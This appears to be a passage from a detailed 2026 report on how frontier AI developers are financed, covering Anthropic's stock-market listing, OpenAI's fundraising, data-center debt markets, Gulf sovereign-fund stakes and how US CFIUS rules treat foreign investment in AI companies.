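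Anthropic followed on November 19. It priced its shares at $83 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares at the same price raised another $26 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). About $2 billion went to the founders for stock they sold, leaving the company about $105 billion before fees. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*). Investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to get only some of them, but the shares still rose more than 30% on the first day.

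OpenAI is still private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that he gave safety concerns as the reason. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the expected listing in the first half of 2027.

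In the meantime OpenAI is selling shares privately, with less success than before. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, then settled for $15 billion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion as AI stocks fell. It had received about $11 billion by November 6, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, and the round was still open on December 1.

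OpenAI needs the money. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, even $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses, though OpenAI may still have much of what it raised in March.

### Money from governments

In a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised $550 billion for projects in the United States, mostly as loans and guarantees from state-backed lenders, in return for lower tariffs. The two countries split the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered its money, after which the United States keeps 90%. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a roughly $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio that a SoftBank subsidiary will run. SoftBank, a private Japanese company, also invests in AI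 independently. It committed $30 billion to OpenAI early in 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

The US government could become an owner too. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving Washington a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). Altman wanted other leading developers to give up stakes of the same size. A government vehicle similar to a sovereign wealth fund would hold the stakes. He argued that this was the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. OpenAI also hoped to ease political pressure in Washington.

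Donating a stake to the government would not pay for any data centers, because the company would give up shares without receiving money. It might make borrowing easier if lenders thought the government wouldn't let a company it partly owned fail, but that would shift some of the risk to taxpayers.

President Trump told TIME that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalizing them, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. His administration already holds shares in 41 companies by the Cato Institute's count, and he has reportedly considered a stake in Nvidia. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Cato's Tad DeHaven argues that a government with a stake in one company can't regulate its competitors fairly.

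The US government has spent little so far by AI standards. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the total for its share deals, across chips, minerals, quantum computing and other industries, at about $30 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic alone raised in November.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI early in 2026 and agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the November placement. Both companies use Nvidia's chips, so part of the money comes back to Nvidia as sales. Critics call this circular financing. They worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is, and that if a developer collapsed, its supplier could lose a customer, the value of its stake in the developer and whatever it had promised the developer's lenders, all at once.

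Nvidia's investments in frontier developers so far are too small to explain most of its sales. Even if the developers had spent the entire sum, nearly $50 billion, on Nvidia's products, that would be less than half of its data-center sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Anthropic also has many customers who don't sell it anything. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%.

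Guarantees are a bigger worry because they cost the guarantor nothing until developers fail to pay. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a program meant to support more than 20 GW through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share of it, its guarantees could approach $600 billion, minus whatever developers had repaid by then. Lenders would reasonably doubt that Broadcom could pay that much, especially since a slump that stopped developers from paying would also cut Broadcom's sales.

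Bond investors demand a larger premium over safe government debt from Broadcom than from the four other big chipmakers Reuters examined, CNA reports. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of potential conflicts of interest because Broadcom both supplies its chips and takes part in leasing them.

### The case that money won't be the first limit

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, mainly because a developer needs only a credible promise to pay rent and a supplier willing to back it, not the full price of its computers. Anthropic's backers bet on such a promise early in 2026, before its revenue rose sharply. That bet looks much safer now, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October.

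Demand from paying customers is also real. In the third quarter, revenue grew 103% at Google's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 39% at Amazon's. Microsoft spent less than planned that quarter, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed outside cloud companies for delivering capacity late. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors his company could fund its plans.

Executives quoted in a sponsored article in The Information are less convinced that capital is the bottleneck than its headline suggests. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets will always have money for projects whose customers have strong credit. Charles Fisher of Lambda said the difficulty is partly timing, since data centers take years to build while demand arrives much faster. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, another cloud company, said Nebius relies on Meta's credit because Meta has promised to buy any computing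 that Nebius can't sell elsewhere.

### The case that it could

Epoch AI published its analysis in August, and lenders have become much more cautious since October. The next table shows how much the spread (the extra interest that investors demand over a safe benchmark) rose in the three months to early December, according to CNA.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 percentage points |
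| Chipmakers | 0.30 points |
| Data center projects | 1.18 points |
| Oracle | 1.78 points |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 points |

A higher interest rate can matter more than the price of electricity. If an owner borrowed the full $38 billion for a site with one gigawatt of IT power, a rate 1.18 percentage points higher would initially add about $450 million a year in interest, roughly three-quarters of the site's electricity bill.

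CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%. At that rate, interest on a $38 billion site would start at $6.7 billion a year. The servers would lose $4.3 billion in value a year if they lasted six years, and adding electricity would bring the total to about $11.6 billion. Rent brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so the owner would have almost nothing left for the building and staff. CoreWeave says it will avoid more unsecured borrowing at these rates through 2027. It can still borrow at 7% to 7.5% when it pledges Nvidia chips as collateral, and it expects such a loan to cover more than 90% of the related spending.

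A strong tenant doesn't always reassure investors either. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, had to make large concessions to sell its bonds in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It sold $2.3 billion of them at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with 7.875% interest. 董 adds in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that some large banks had become choosier about data center loans but that no major deal had failed.

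By late October some AI infrastructure debt yielded more than 10%, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Elon Musk warned that hundreds of small cloud companies could fail because they can't find new financing. Analysts at Citadel Securities worried that even the technology giants might suffer because these companies use their own credit to support so many outside projects, though the analysts weren't forecasting a credit crunch.

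Power shortages make the financing problem worse. In November, S&P Global Ratings downgraded Edged Compute's bonds after transmission delays pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028. Some banks responded to Oracle's force majeure notice over the New Mexico site by examining the terms of their other loans more closely. Lenders can't predict when rent payments will start if they don't know when a site will get electricity, so each delayed grid connection raises the cost of borrowing for the next project.

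Aging chips add to the risk. Hood said that about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived assets, mostly chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If newer chips made them unprofitable after three years, the yearly cost of a gigawatt in Epoch AI's model would exceed the rent. Anthropic's lenders limited this risk by matching the debt to a five-year lease, but two years of payments would still remain if the machines were no longer worth running after three.

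Revenue may also fall short of what the developers have promised to spend. Anthropic has committed to pay more than $70 billion within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. If the $450 billion includes the $70 billion, the rest would average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion would have to grow by about 45% to cover that, and by more to pay staff as well. Its revenue has grown much faster so far. Business Today attributes Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to the cost of computing, but Anews attributes most of the nine-month loss of $104 billion to accounting changes in the value of the company's convertible notes. Anthropic's operations roughly broke even in the second and third quarters.

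Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers' financing becomes scarce or expensive, computing capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The autumn selloff has made that warning more credible for developers that rent from small cloud companies than Epoch AI's optimism would suggest. It changes little for the industry as a whole, since the four biggest hyperscalers still borrow almost as cheaply as before and could take over sites that weaker companies can't finish.

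### How much Gulf money matters

*What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon pass $1 trillion. Even $50 billion a year would be only 5% of that. The state funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, but they can't put most of it into one industry, and the war in Iran has reduced the oil and gas income that supplies them. If Gulf investors withdrew completely, the hyperscalers' plans would hardly change.

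Developers without a cloud business depend more on outside investors. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising income, and Amazon can pay for chips out of its cloud income. OpenAI loses money every quarter and has to sell shares to fund itself. A group of Emirati investors joined its autumn funding round, which totals at most $20 billion, so a few billion dollars from them would be a large share of what OpenAI could raise.

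Money from shareholders also lets a developer borrow, so it can spend more than it raises by selling shares. If lenders cover 90% of a project's cost, as they do for CoreWeave's best-secured loan, a developer can start a $50 billion project with $5 billion from shareholders. If it couldn't raise the $5 billion, it might lose the loans as well.

Gulf funds also let developers raise money without relying on their suppliers. Of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, Amazon provided $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and both companies sell computing to OpenAI. A state fund has no chips to sell, though it may want a data center in its own country in return. Developers who turn down Gulf money may therefore depend more on Amazon, Google or Nvidia.

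Companies that can sell shares on the stock market have an alternative to money from foreign states. In a memo that leaked in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East could easily supply $100 billion or more. Anthropic raised about that much from its listing and placement in a single week. It can now refuse conditions from a foreign state that it might have had to consider a year earlier. OpenAI is much less able to refuse such conditions until its own listing, particularly if AI stocks keep falling.

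## What have foreign state funds bought, and what control does US law allow them?

Gulf state funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The few stakes whose size outsiders can estimate are around 1% or 2% at most, and none is publicly known to include a board seat. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. It generally can't review a stake that small unless the investor also gets private technical information, a board role or a say in decisions. A fund can still gain influence if the developer hopes for more of its money or does other business with the fund's government.

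### The known stakes

The table lists the main known purchases, drawn largely from The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026), and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX, which appears most often, is an investment company in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates. Startups name their funding rounds alphabetically, starting with Series A.

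| Developer | Investor | Date and round | Amount | Known role or rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | 2025, at a $300 billion valuation | undisclosed | none known |
| OpenAI | MGX | March 2026, $122 billion round | undisclosed | co-led the round |
| Anthropic | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 2024, shares from FTX | about $500 million | none known |
| Anthropic | MGX | February 2026, $30 billion Series G | undisclosed | co-led the round |
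| Anthropic | MGX | May 2026, $65 billion Series H | undisclosed | none known |
| Anthropic | MGX | November 2026, stock-market listing | undisclosed | ordinary shares |
| Anthropic | Abu Dhabi Investment Council | before the listing | undisclosed | none known |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | by June 2026 | undisclosed | none known |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | three rounds, 2025–2026 | over $4.5 billion | co-led Series G, data-center partner |
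| xAI | Qatar and Oman Investment Authorities | December 2024, Series C | undisclosed | none known |
| xAI | MGX | January 2026, $20 billion Series E | undisclosed | none known |
| xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | early 2026, Series E | $3 billion | "significant" minority shareholder |

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has no known direct stake in any of the three, but it backs the AI company Humain. Other Gulf money comes from companies that aren't state funds. Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding invested in xAI in 2024, and two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, invested in SpaceX in 2022.

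MGX's reported gain on its Anthropic stake implies that it owns more than about 1.1% of the company. An MGX spokesperson told The National that the unrealized gain was about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, so the gain alone equals about 1.1% of the company, and the stake's full value also includes what MGX paid for it.

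GIC's purchases allow a rough estimate of the difference. Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’* puts the value of GIC's shares at about $15 billion at the listing price of $83. At the first close they were worth about $17.6 billion, 3.9 times the $4.5 billion GIC had invested. If MGX's shares rose in the same proportion, they cost about $7 billion and were worth $27 billion, or 1.5% of Anthropic. MGX also bought shares in the listing, and those had risen much less by then, so its stake may be somewhat bigger.

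Humain's stake in xAI became a smaller share of a much larger company when xAI merged with SpaceX and Humain's shares converted into SpaceX shares. SpaceX listed at $1.77 trillion. Even if Humain's $3 billion stake had doubled in value by then, it would have been about 0.3% of SpaceX.

Spark Capital, an American firm that invested early, is the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). MGX does seek board seats in some of its other deals. In September 2025 it was in talks to join the board of TikTok's new American business, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025).

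### Who runs MGX

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Khan reports that Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a board meeting in September 2025 that reviewed and endorsed MGX's major investments, including its latest purchase of OpenAI shares.

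Some of the money MGX invests comes from outside investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The National reports that the money came from investors around the world and that MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. Outside investors in a fund usually don't choose what it buys, so they don't necessarily weaken Abu Dhabi's influence over MGX.

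MGX's founders also do business with the developers it invests in. One founder, G42, is building a one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi with Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI, in which MGX owns shares, and other partners.

### How Anthropic changed course

In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was seeking buyers for its 7.84% stake in Anthropic. Anthropic considered several sovereign wealth funds but privately ruled out Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which relays a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. A later CNBC report, republished as NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*, gives national security as the reason.

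A company owned by Mubadala then bought part of FTX's stake. The purchase gave Anthropic an Emirati shareholder but no new money, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. According to Semafor, Anthropic first ruled out money from the whole region on national-security and moral grounds, which is a broader policy than CNBC described. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic was willing to accept an Emirati buyer for existing shares but not to raise new money from the Gulf.

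Anthropic changed its position on Gulf investment in 2025, when Amodei told employees in a leaked memo that the company would seek it. MGX already owned some Anthropic shares when it helped lead the February 2026 round, which raised $30 billion and valued the company at $380 billion. *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic named GIC and the American firm Coatue as the main leads and MGX as one of five others.

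In May MGX joined the next funding round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion. MGX said the money would support safety research, more computing and new products, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). MGX bought more shares in the November listing. No Saudi state fund is known to own shares in Anthropic, so Anthropic may have changed its policy only for the other Gulf states.

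### When a foreign investor has control

CFIUS, which the Treasury Department chairs, can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets, choosing its senior managers or setting its rules for handling private technical information. An investor can have control without ever using it. The examples in the next table come from *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

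| Stake | Other terms | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | may end the company's important contracts | yes |
| 9% | may veto the dismissal of senior executives | yes |
| 13% | one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | no |
| 20% | a binding promise that rules out control | no |
| 50%, split equally among five investors | the five vote together | yes |

Standard minority shareholder protections include the power to stop a company from selling all its assets and the right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones. They protect the value of an investor's stake without letting the investor run the business.

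CFIUS doesn't treat a stake of 10% or less as control if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. But the first two examples show that a small stake isn't necessarily passive. CFIUS also considers whether several investors answer to the same foreign state. That could matter for Anthropic, whose shareholders have included MGX, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council.

### Reviews without control

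CFIUS can also review some investments that don't give control, but only in businesses that work with critical technology (mainly technology under export controls), critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Frontier AI developers probably meet at least the data criterion, since they store private conversations from very large numbers of users.

For such a business, even a tiny stake can be what the rules call a covered investment. FindLaw, a legal reference site, sets out the definition. The investor must get at least one of the following:

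- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings
- involvement in important decisions beyond voting its shares

Financial reports don't count as technical information, so a fund can see a developer's private sales forecasts without making its stake a covered investment. But a confidential briefing on how an unreleased model works could make the stake a covered investment. If a passive investor later gets new rights, CFIUS can review that change as a separate transaction, according to the text of the 2020 rules on govinfo.

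### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary, but two rules make some of them mandatory. The first requires the parties to file if a foreign state has at least 49% of the voting interest in the investor and the deal gives the investor at least 25% of the voting interest in the American business. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, CFIUS treats a majority owner of the investor as having all of it. If a government owns 75% of a parent company that owns 51% of the investor, the government's interest in the investor is therefore 75%, which meets the 49% threshold. If the parent owned only 49% of the investor, the government's interest would be 75% of 49%, or about 37%, which is below the threshold.

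When a fund has an outside manager, CFIUS applies the 49% test to ownership of the manager. A state could therefore provide most of the fund's capital without meeting the test.

The second rule, in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, has no minimum percentage. It applies when an investor gets control of, or makes a covered investment in, a business that develops critical technology, if exporting that technology to the investor would require a license. The government in effect assumes that an investor with special access might receive the technology. Under either rule, the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal, though some funds with American managers are exempt.

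Parties may choose to file even when filing is voluntary, because an investor that doesn't file risks a review years later. CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, according to Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program*. CFIUS looks for unfiled deals in news reports, commercial databases and tips from the public. In 2025 it identified thousands, investigated 90 and asked for filings in nine cases.

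### What happens during a review

The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a longer notice. A notice leads to a review of up to 45 days and, if concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 more. Mondaq's *What CFIUS’s 2025 Annual Report Means For Cross-Border Transactions* reports that CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025 and opened investigations into 114 of the notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices, nearly all after an investigation had begun.

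CFIUS can approve a deal on conditions, usually through a mitigation agreement. It imposed conditions on 25 of the notices filed in 2025, or 12%. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report Highlights Increasing National Security Scrutiny* lists limits on technology transfer, controls on where data is stored and requirements to keep facilities in certain places. An AI developer could, for instance, let a state fund observe board meetings but exclude it from discussions of model design. Officials were monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year. If no conditions would adequately address the national security risk, CFIUS can recommend that the president block the deal or order the investor to sell.

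CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell whether it reviewed any of MGX's purchases of shares in AI companies. MGX may have filed even where it didn't have to.

### A 3% stake without a board seat

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government wants to buy 3% of Anthropic at the listing price. The stake would cost about $45 billion. The fund would get ordinary shares and the same information as any other shareholder, but no board seat, board observer or side agreement.

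Such a purchase wouldn't give the fund control. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* The other shareholders share the remaining 49.9%, so a 3% stake would carry about 1.5% of the votes, or somewhat more because Amazon and Google own non-voting shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors.

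The purchase also would not be a covered investment, because the fund gets none of the three special rights. Neither mandatory-filing rule applies, because the fund has far less than 25% of the votes and the critical-technology rule applies only if there is control or a covered investment. The fund could therefore complete the purchase without telling CFIUS. The next table shows how adding other terms would change the result.

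| Terms added to the 3% stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Is filing mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| private financial forecasts | no | no |
| briefings on secret technical work | yes | if export rules would require a license |
| a board observer | yes | if export rules would require a license |
| a veto over dismissing the chief executive | yes, as control | if export rules would require a license |

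The 25% rule for state investors is unlikely ever to apply to Anthropic, because the founders' special share means a fund would have to buy about half of the ordinary voting shares to reach 25% of the total votes. In practice, whether a state fund must file depends much more on special access than on how many shares it buys.

A state fund can also invest through an American venture fund that buys the shares. In one example from the eCFR, a foreign investor sits on a fund's advisory board, which controls none of the fund's decisions. The investor has no board role or say in the company the fund bought into and gets none of its technical information, so the investor's indirect stake isn't a covered investment.

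### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum issued in February 2025, calls for tougher scrutiny of Chinese investment and faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they avoid close ties to American adversaries. It also welcomes passive investment from any country, as long as the investor gets no managerial influence or private technical information. The policy therefore encourages purchases like the one in the 3% example.

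Treasury announced the fast track in May 2025 and tested it with investors that often file with CFIUS. In February 2026 it asked for public comments on a permanent version, the Known Investor Program. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS Seeks Comment On Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that investors would give CFIUS information about themselves before they had a deal to file, so that officials could review later deals faster.

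Under the proposed criteria, an investor must have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the previous three years and expect to file another within a year, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026). It must also describe who invests in its funds, whom it often invests with and how far removed it is from China and other adversary countries. If MGX applied, CFIUS would probably want to know about G42. Investors admitted to the program would still have to make any mandatory filings, and CFIUS would judge each deal separately.

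In October 2026, CFIUS was still limiting its fast-track program to invited investors. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the government expects to introduce the full program in 2027. It would mainly help funds with larger deals, such as buying a data-center company, because small passive stakes don't need a review.

The COINS Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts American investment abroad but doesn't limit foreign stakes in American developers. Treasury's proposed rule under the act would ban many private American investments in AI developers in China and other listed countries, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026).

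### Influence through repeat funding

An investor that may put in more money can have influence without any special rights. Gulf News reported that MGX's purchase in March 2026 was its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, so MGX has invested at least six times. OpenAI's managers have a reason to stay on good terms with MGX before they raise money again.

CFIUS can consider informal arrangements when it decides whether an investor has control. But being able to refuse further investment doesn't let a fund make decisions for the company, and CFIUS has no separate test for a developer's dependence on future money. Co-leading a round doesn't change this unless it comes with special rights.

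The more a developer needs money, the more this influence matters. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, before its stock-market listing. Its computing commitments are much larger than that, but for now it could do without any one investor more easily than OpenAI could.

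### Influence through commercial contracts

State funds often offer developers more than money. In August 2026 Anthropic partnered with GIC and the investment firm Macquarie Asset Management to build data centers. Chong reports that GIC also introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders and helped the company expand abroad. GIC's stake of about 1% gives it few votes, but Anthropic could lose this help if the relationship broke down.

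CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, so it usually can't review an ordinary contract to rent computers or build a site. It can review a contract that lets a foreign company control an American one, but most supply contracts don't do that. The government can separately set conditions on data centers abroad through export licenses for AI chips.

A state fund can also gain a commercial tie to AI developers by owning a company that leases data centers to them. MGX and partners including the investment firm BlackRock bought Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion. CFIUS could review a purchase like that because Aligned is an American business, but it generally wouldn't review each lease that Aligned later signs with an AI developer.

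### Shares bought after a listing

Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, a state fund can buy them without negotiating with the company. MGX has added to its Anthropic stake through the listing, and its board has discussed its SpaceX investment since SpaceX went public. CFIUS still has authority if a series of purchases leads to control. Ordinary shares bought on an exchange usually carry no special access, so purchases that stop short of control usually fall outside its review.

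These purchases also give the funds little direct power, at least at Anthropic. If MGX, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council each bought 3% of the shares, they would together own 9% but have only about 4.5% of the votes, or somewhat more because of the nonvoting shares. CFIUS could treat the three as related, but the founders could still outvote them.

A stock market listing can make state ownership more visible. American securities rules generally require investors to disclose stakes of more than 5% in a class of voting shares, a threshold that could be as high as about $75 billion of stock at Anthropic. Large investment managers must also report their American shares each quarter, as PIF already does. Those reports could reveal much smaller stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, while OpenAI's owners can keep theirs private until it lists.

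## What is the national-security case for accepting foreign state money?

The best security argument for taking Gulf money is that a developer short of cash may fall behind rivals that accept it. This argument applied to Anthropic much better in mid-2025 than it does now, and it currently applies best to OpenAI. Supporters also say the money draws Gulf states away from China and adds to American computing capacity, but much of the evidence for both claims consists of promises. They also say that a small stake without special rights gives a state profits but no say in the company's decisions, which is mostly true if the developer won't need the state's money again.

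### Falling behind rivals that accept

Dario Amodei made the competition argument in a 2025 Slack message to Anthropic's employees, which Wired obtained. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes its main passages. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without the $100 billion or more that he thought the Middle East could invest. OpenAI already had Emirati backing for its data centers. If Anthropic refused, Gulf funds could invest the same money in its rivals, so refusing would change which company led without keeping the money out of AI. Amodei planned to approach the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

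This business argument becomes a national-security argument only if the country is safer with Anthropic in the lead than with OpenAI or xAI, and every developer can make that claim about itself. All three companies are American, so if one of them refused foreign state money, that wouldn't by itself help China.

Amodei himself raised the main objection, which is that he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by tying themselves ever more closely to the Middle East. Suppose two developers can each raise $50 billion elsewhere, and a Gulf fund has $20 billion to invest. If only one accepts, it has $70 billion and its rival has $50 billion. If both accept and split the money, each has $60 billion. Neither has gained on the other compared with both refusing, but both now have a foreign state as a shareholder.

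He replied that the industry had no common policy, which left Anthropic "stuck with it as an individual company". That is a fair reason for one company to accept the money, but it also supports a rule binding all of them. The drawback of such a rule is that OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money that Google, with its advertising income, doesn't need.

Critics also see a conflict with Anthropic's stated aims. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts the company's Emirati shareholder with its argument, in a May 2026 policy paper, that democracies must lead in AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that Abu Dhabi resembles China in its heavy use of AI surveillance. Amodei had admitted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and called this a real downside. A defender of the deal could reply that the Emirates,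 unlike China, aren't competing to build the most powerful AI. The national-security case then depends much more on China being the greater danger than on keeping AI out of the hands of authoritarian governments.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

Anthropic's later accounts suggest that it could have done without Gulf investors. Based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held all but $9.4 billion of it. By the earlier estimate, MGX provided about $7 billion, or 5% of the total raised. Even if all the Gulf funds together had provided three times as much, Anthropic could have turned them down and still had about $110 billion.

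Unspent money can still help a company secure computing. Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing, even if it doesn't use it, according to figures that thezvi quotes. Suppliers are more likely to sign such contracts with a company that has plenty of cash, though $110 billion in cash would probably have reassured them nearly as well as $130 billion.

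Amodei's argument was reasonable when he made it in mid-2025. Anthropic had just lost $2.1 billion on its operations in six months, on revenue of $1.2 billion. But customers and other investors then supplied far more money than he could have counted on, and a year later the company's half-year revenue was nearly 14 times as high.

By November 2026 Anthropic had many sources of capital outside the Gulf. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) names the seven investors in its $26 billion private placement, none of them from the Gulf: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. MGX bought shares in the public offering, but demand was so high that others would have bought them.

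OpenAI and xAI probably relied more on Gulf money. Humain alone provided $3 billion of xAI's $20 billion round, or 15%. MGX was a founding partner in Stargate, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, and it helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. OpenAI hasn't said how much MGX invested, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have fallen behind without that money. There is also no similar company that refused Gulf money throughout to compare it with. The closest case is Anthropic before the memo. It had ruled out raising money in the Gulf, according to Semafor, and was at the frontier anyway.

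### Drawing the Gulf away from China

Gulf states can buy AI technology from either the United States or China. Partnerships with American companies offer them advanced chips and a share of the profits, and they could lose both if they passed technology to Beijing. According to the alignment argument, Gulf states that invest more with American companies will therefore work less with Chinese ones, and China would lose customers, capital and a possible route to American chips.

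Officials in the Trump administration have made this case since 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the Gulf deals would "help lock in the American tech stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. David Sacks, then its AI and cryptocurrency adviser, said he couldn't understand how anyone worried about China could oppose the deals, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). In their May 2025 agreement with the United States, the Emirates promised to bring their national-security rules closer to America's.

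The best-known example is G42, the Abu Dhabi company that co-founded MGX. In November 2023 The New York Times reported on its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, which is under American sanctions. The Decoder reports that US intelligence agencies were concerned G42 could pass advanced American technology to China. Weeks later G42 said it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, according to Lim (2024). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. By then G42 had agreed with the US government to divest from China and switch to American technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China* (2024). Microsoft says a binding agreement backs the partnership and gives assurances to the US and UAE governments.

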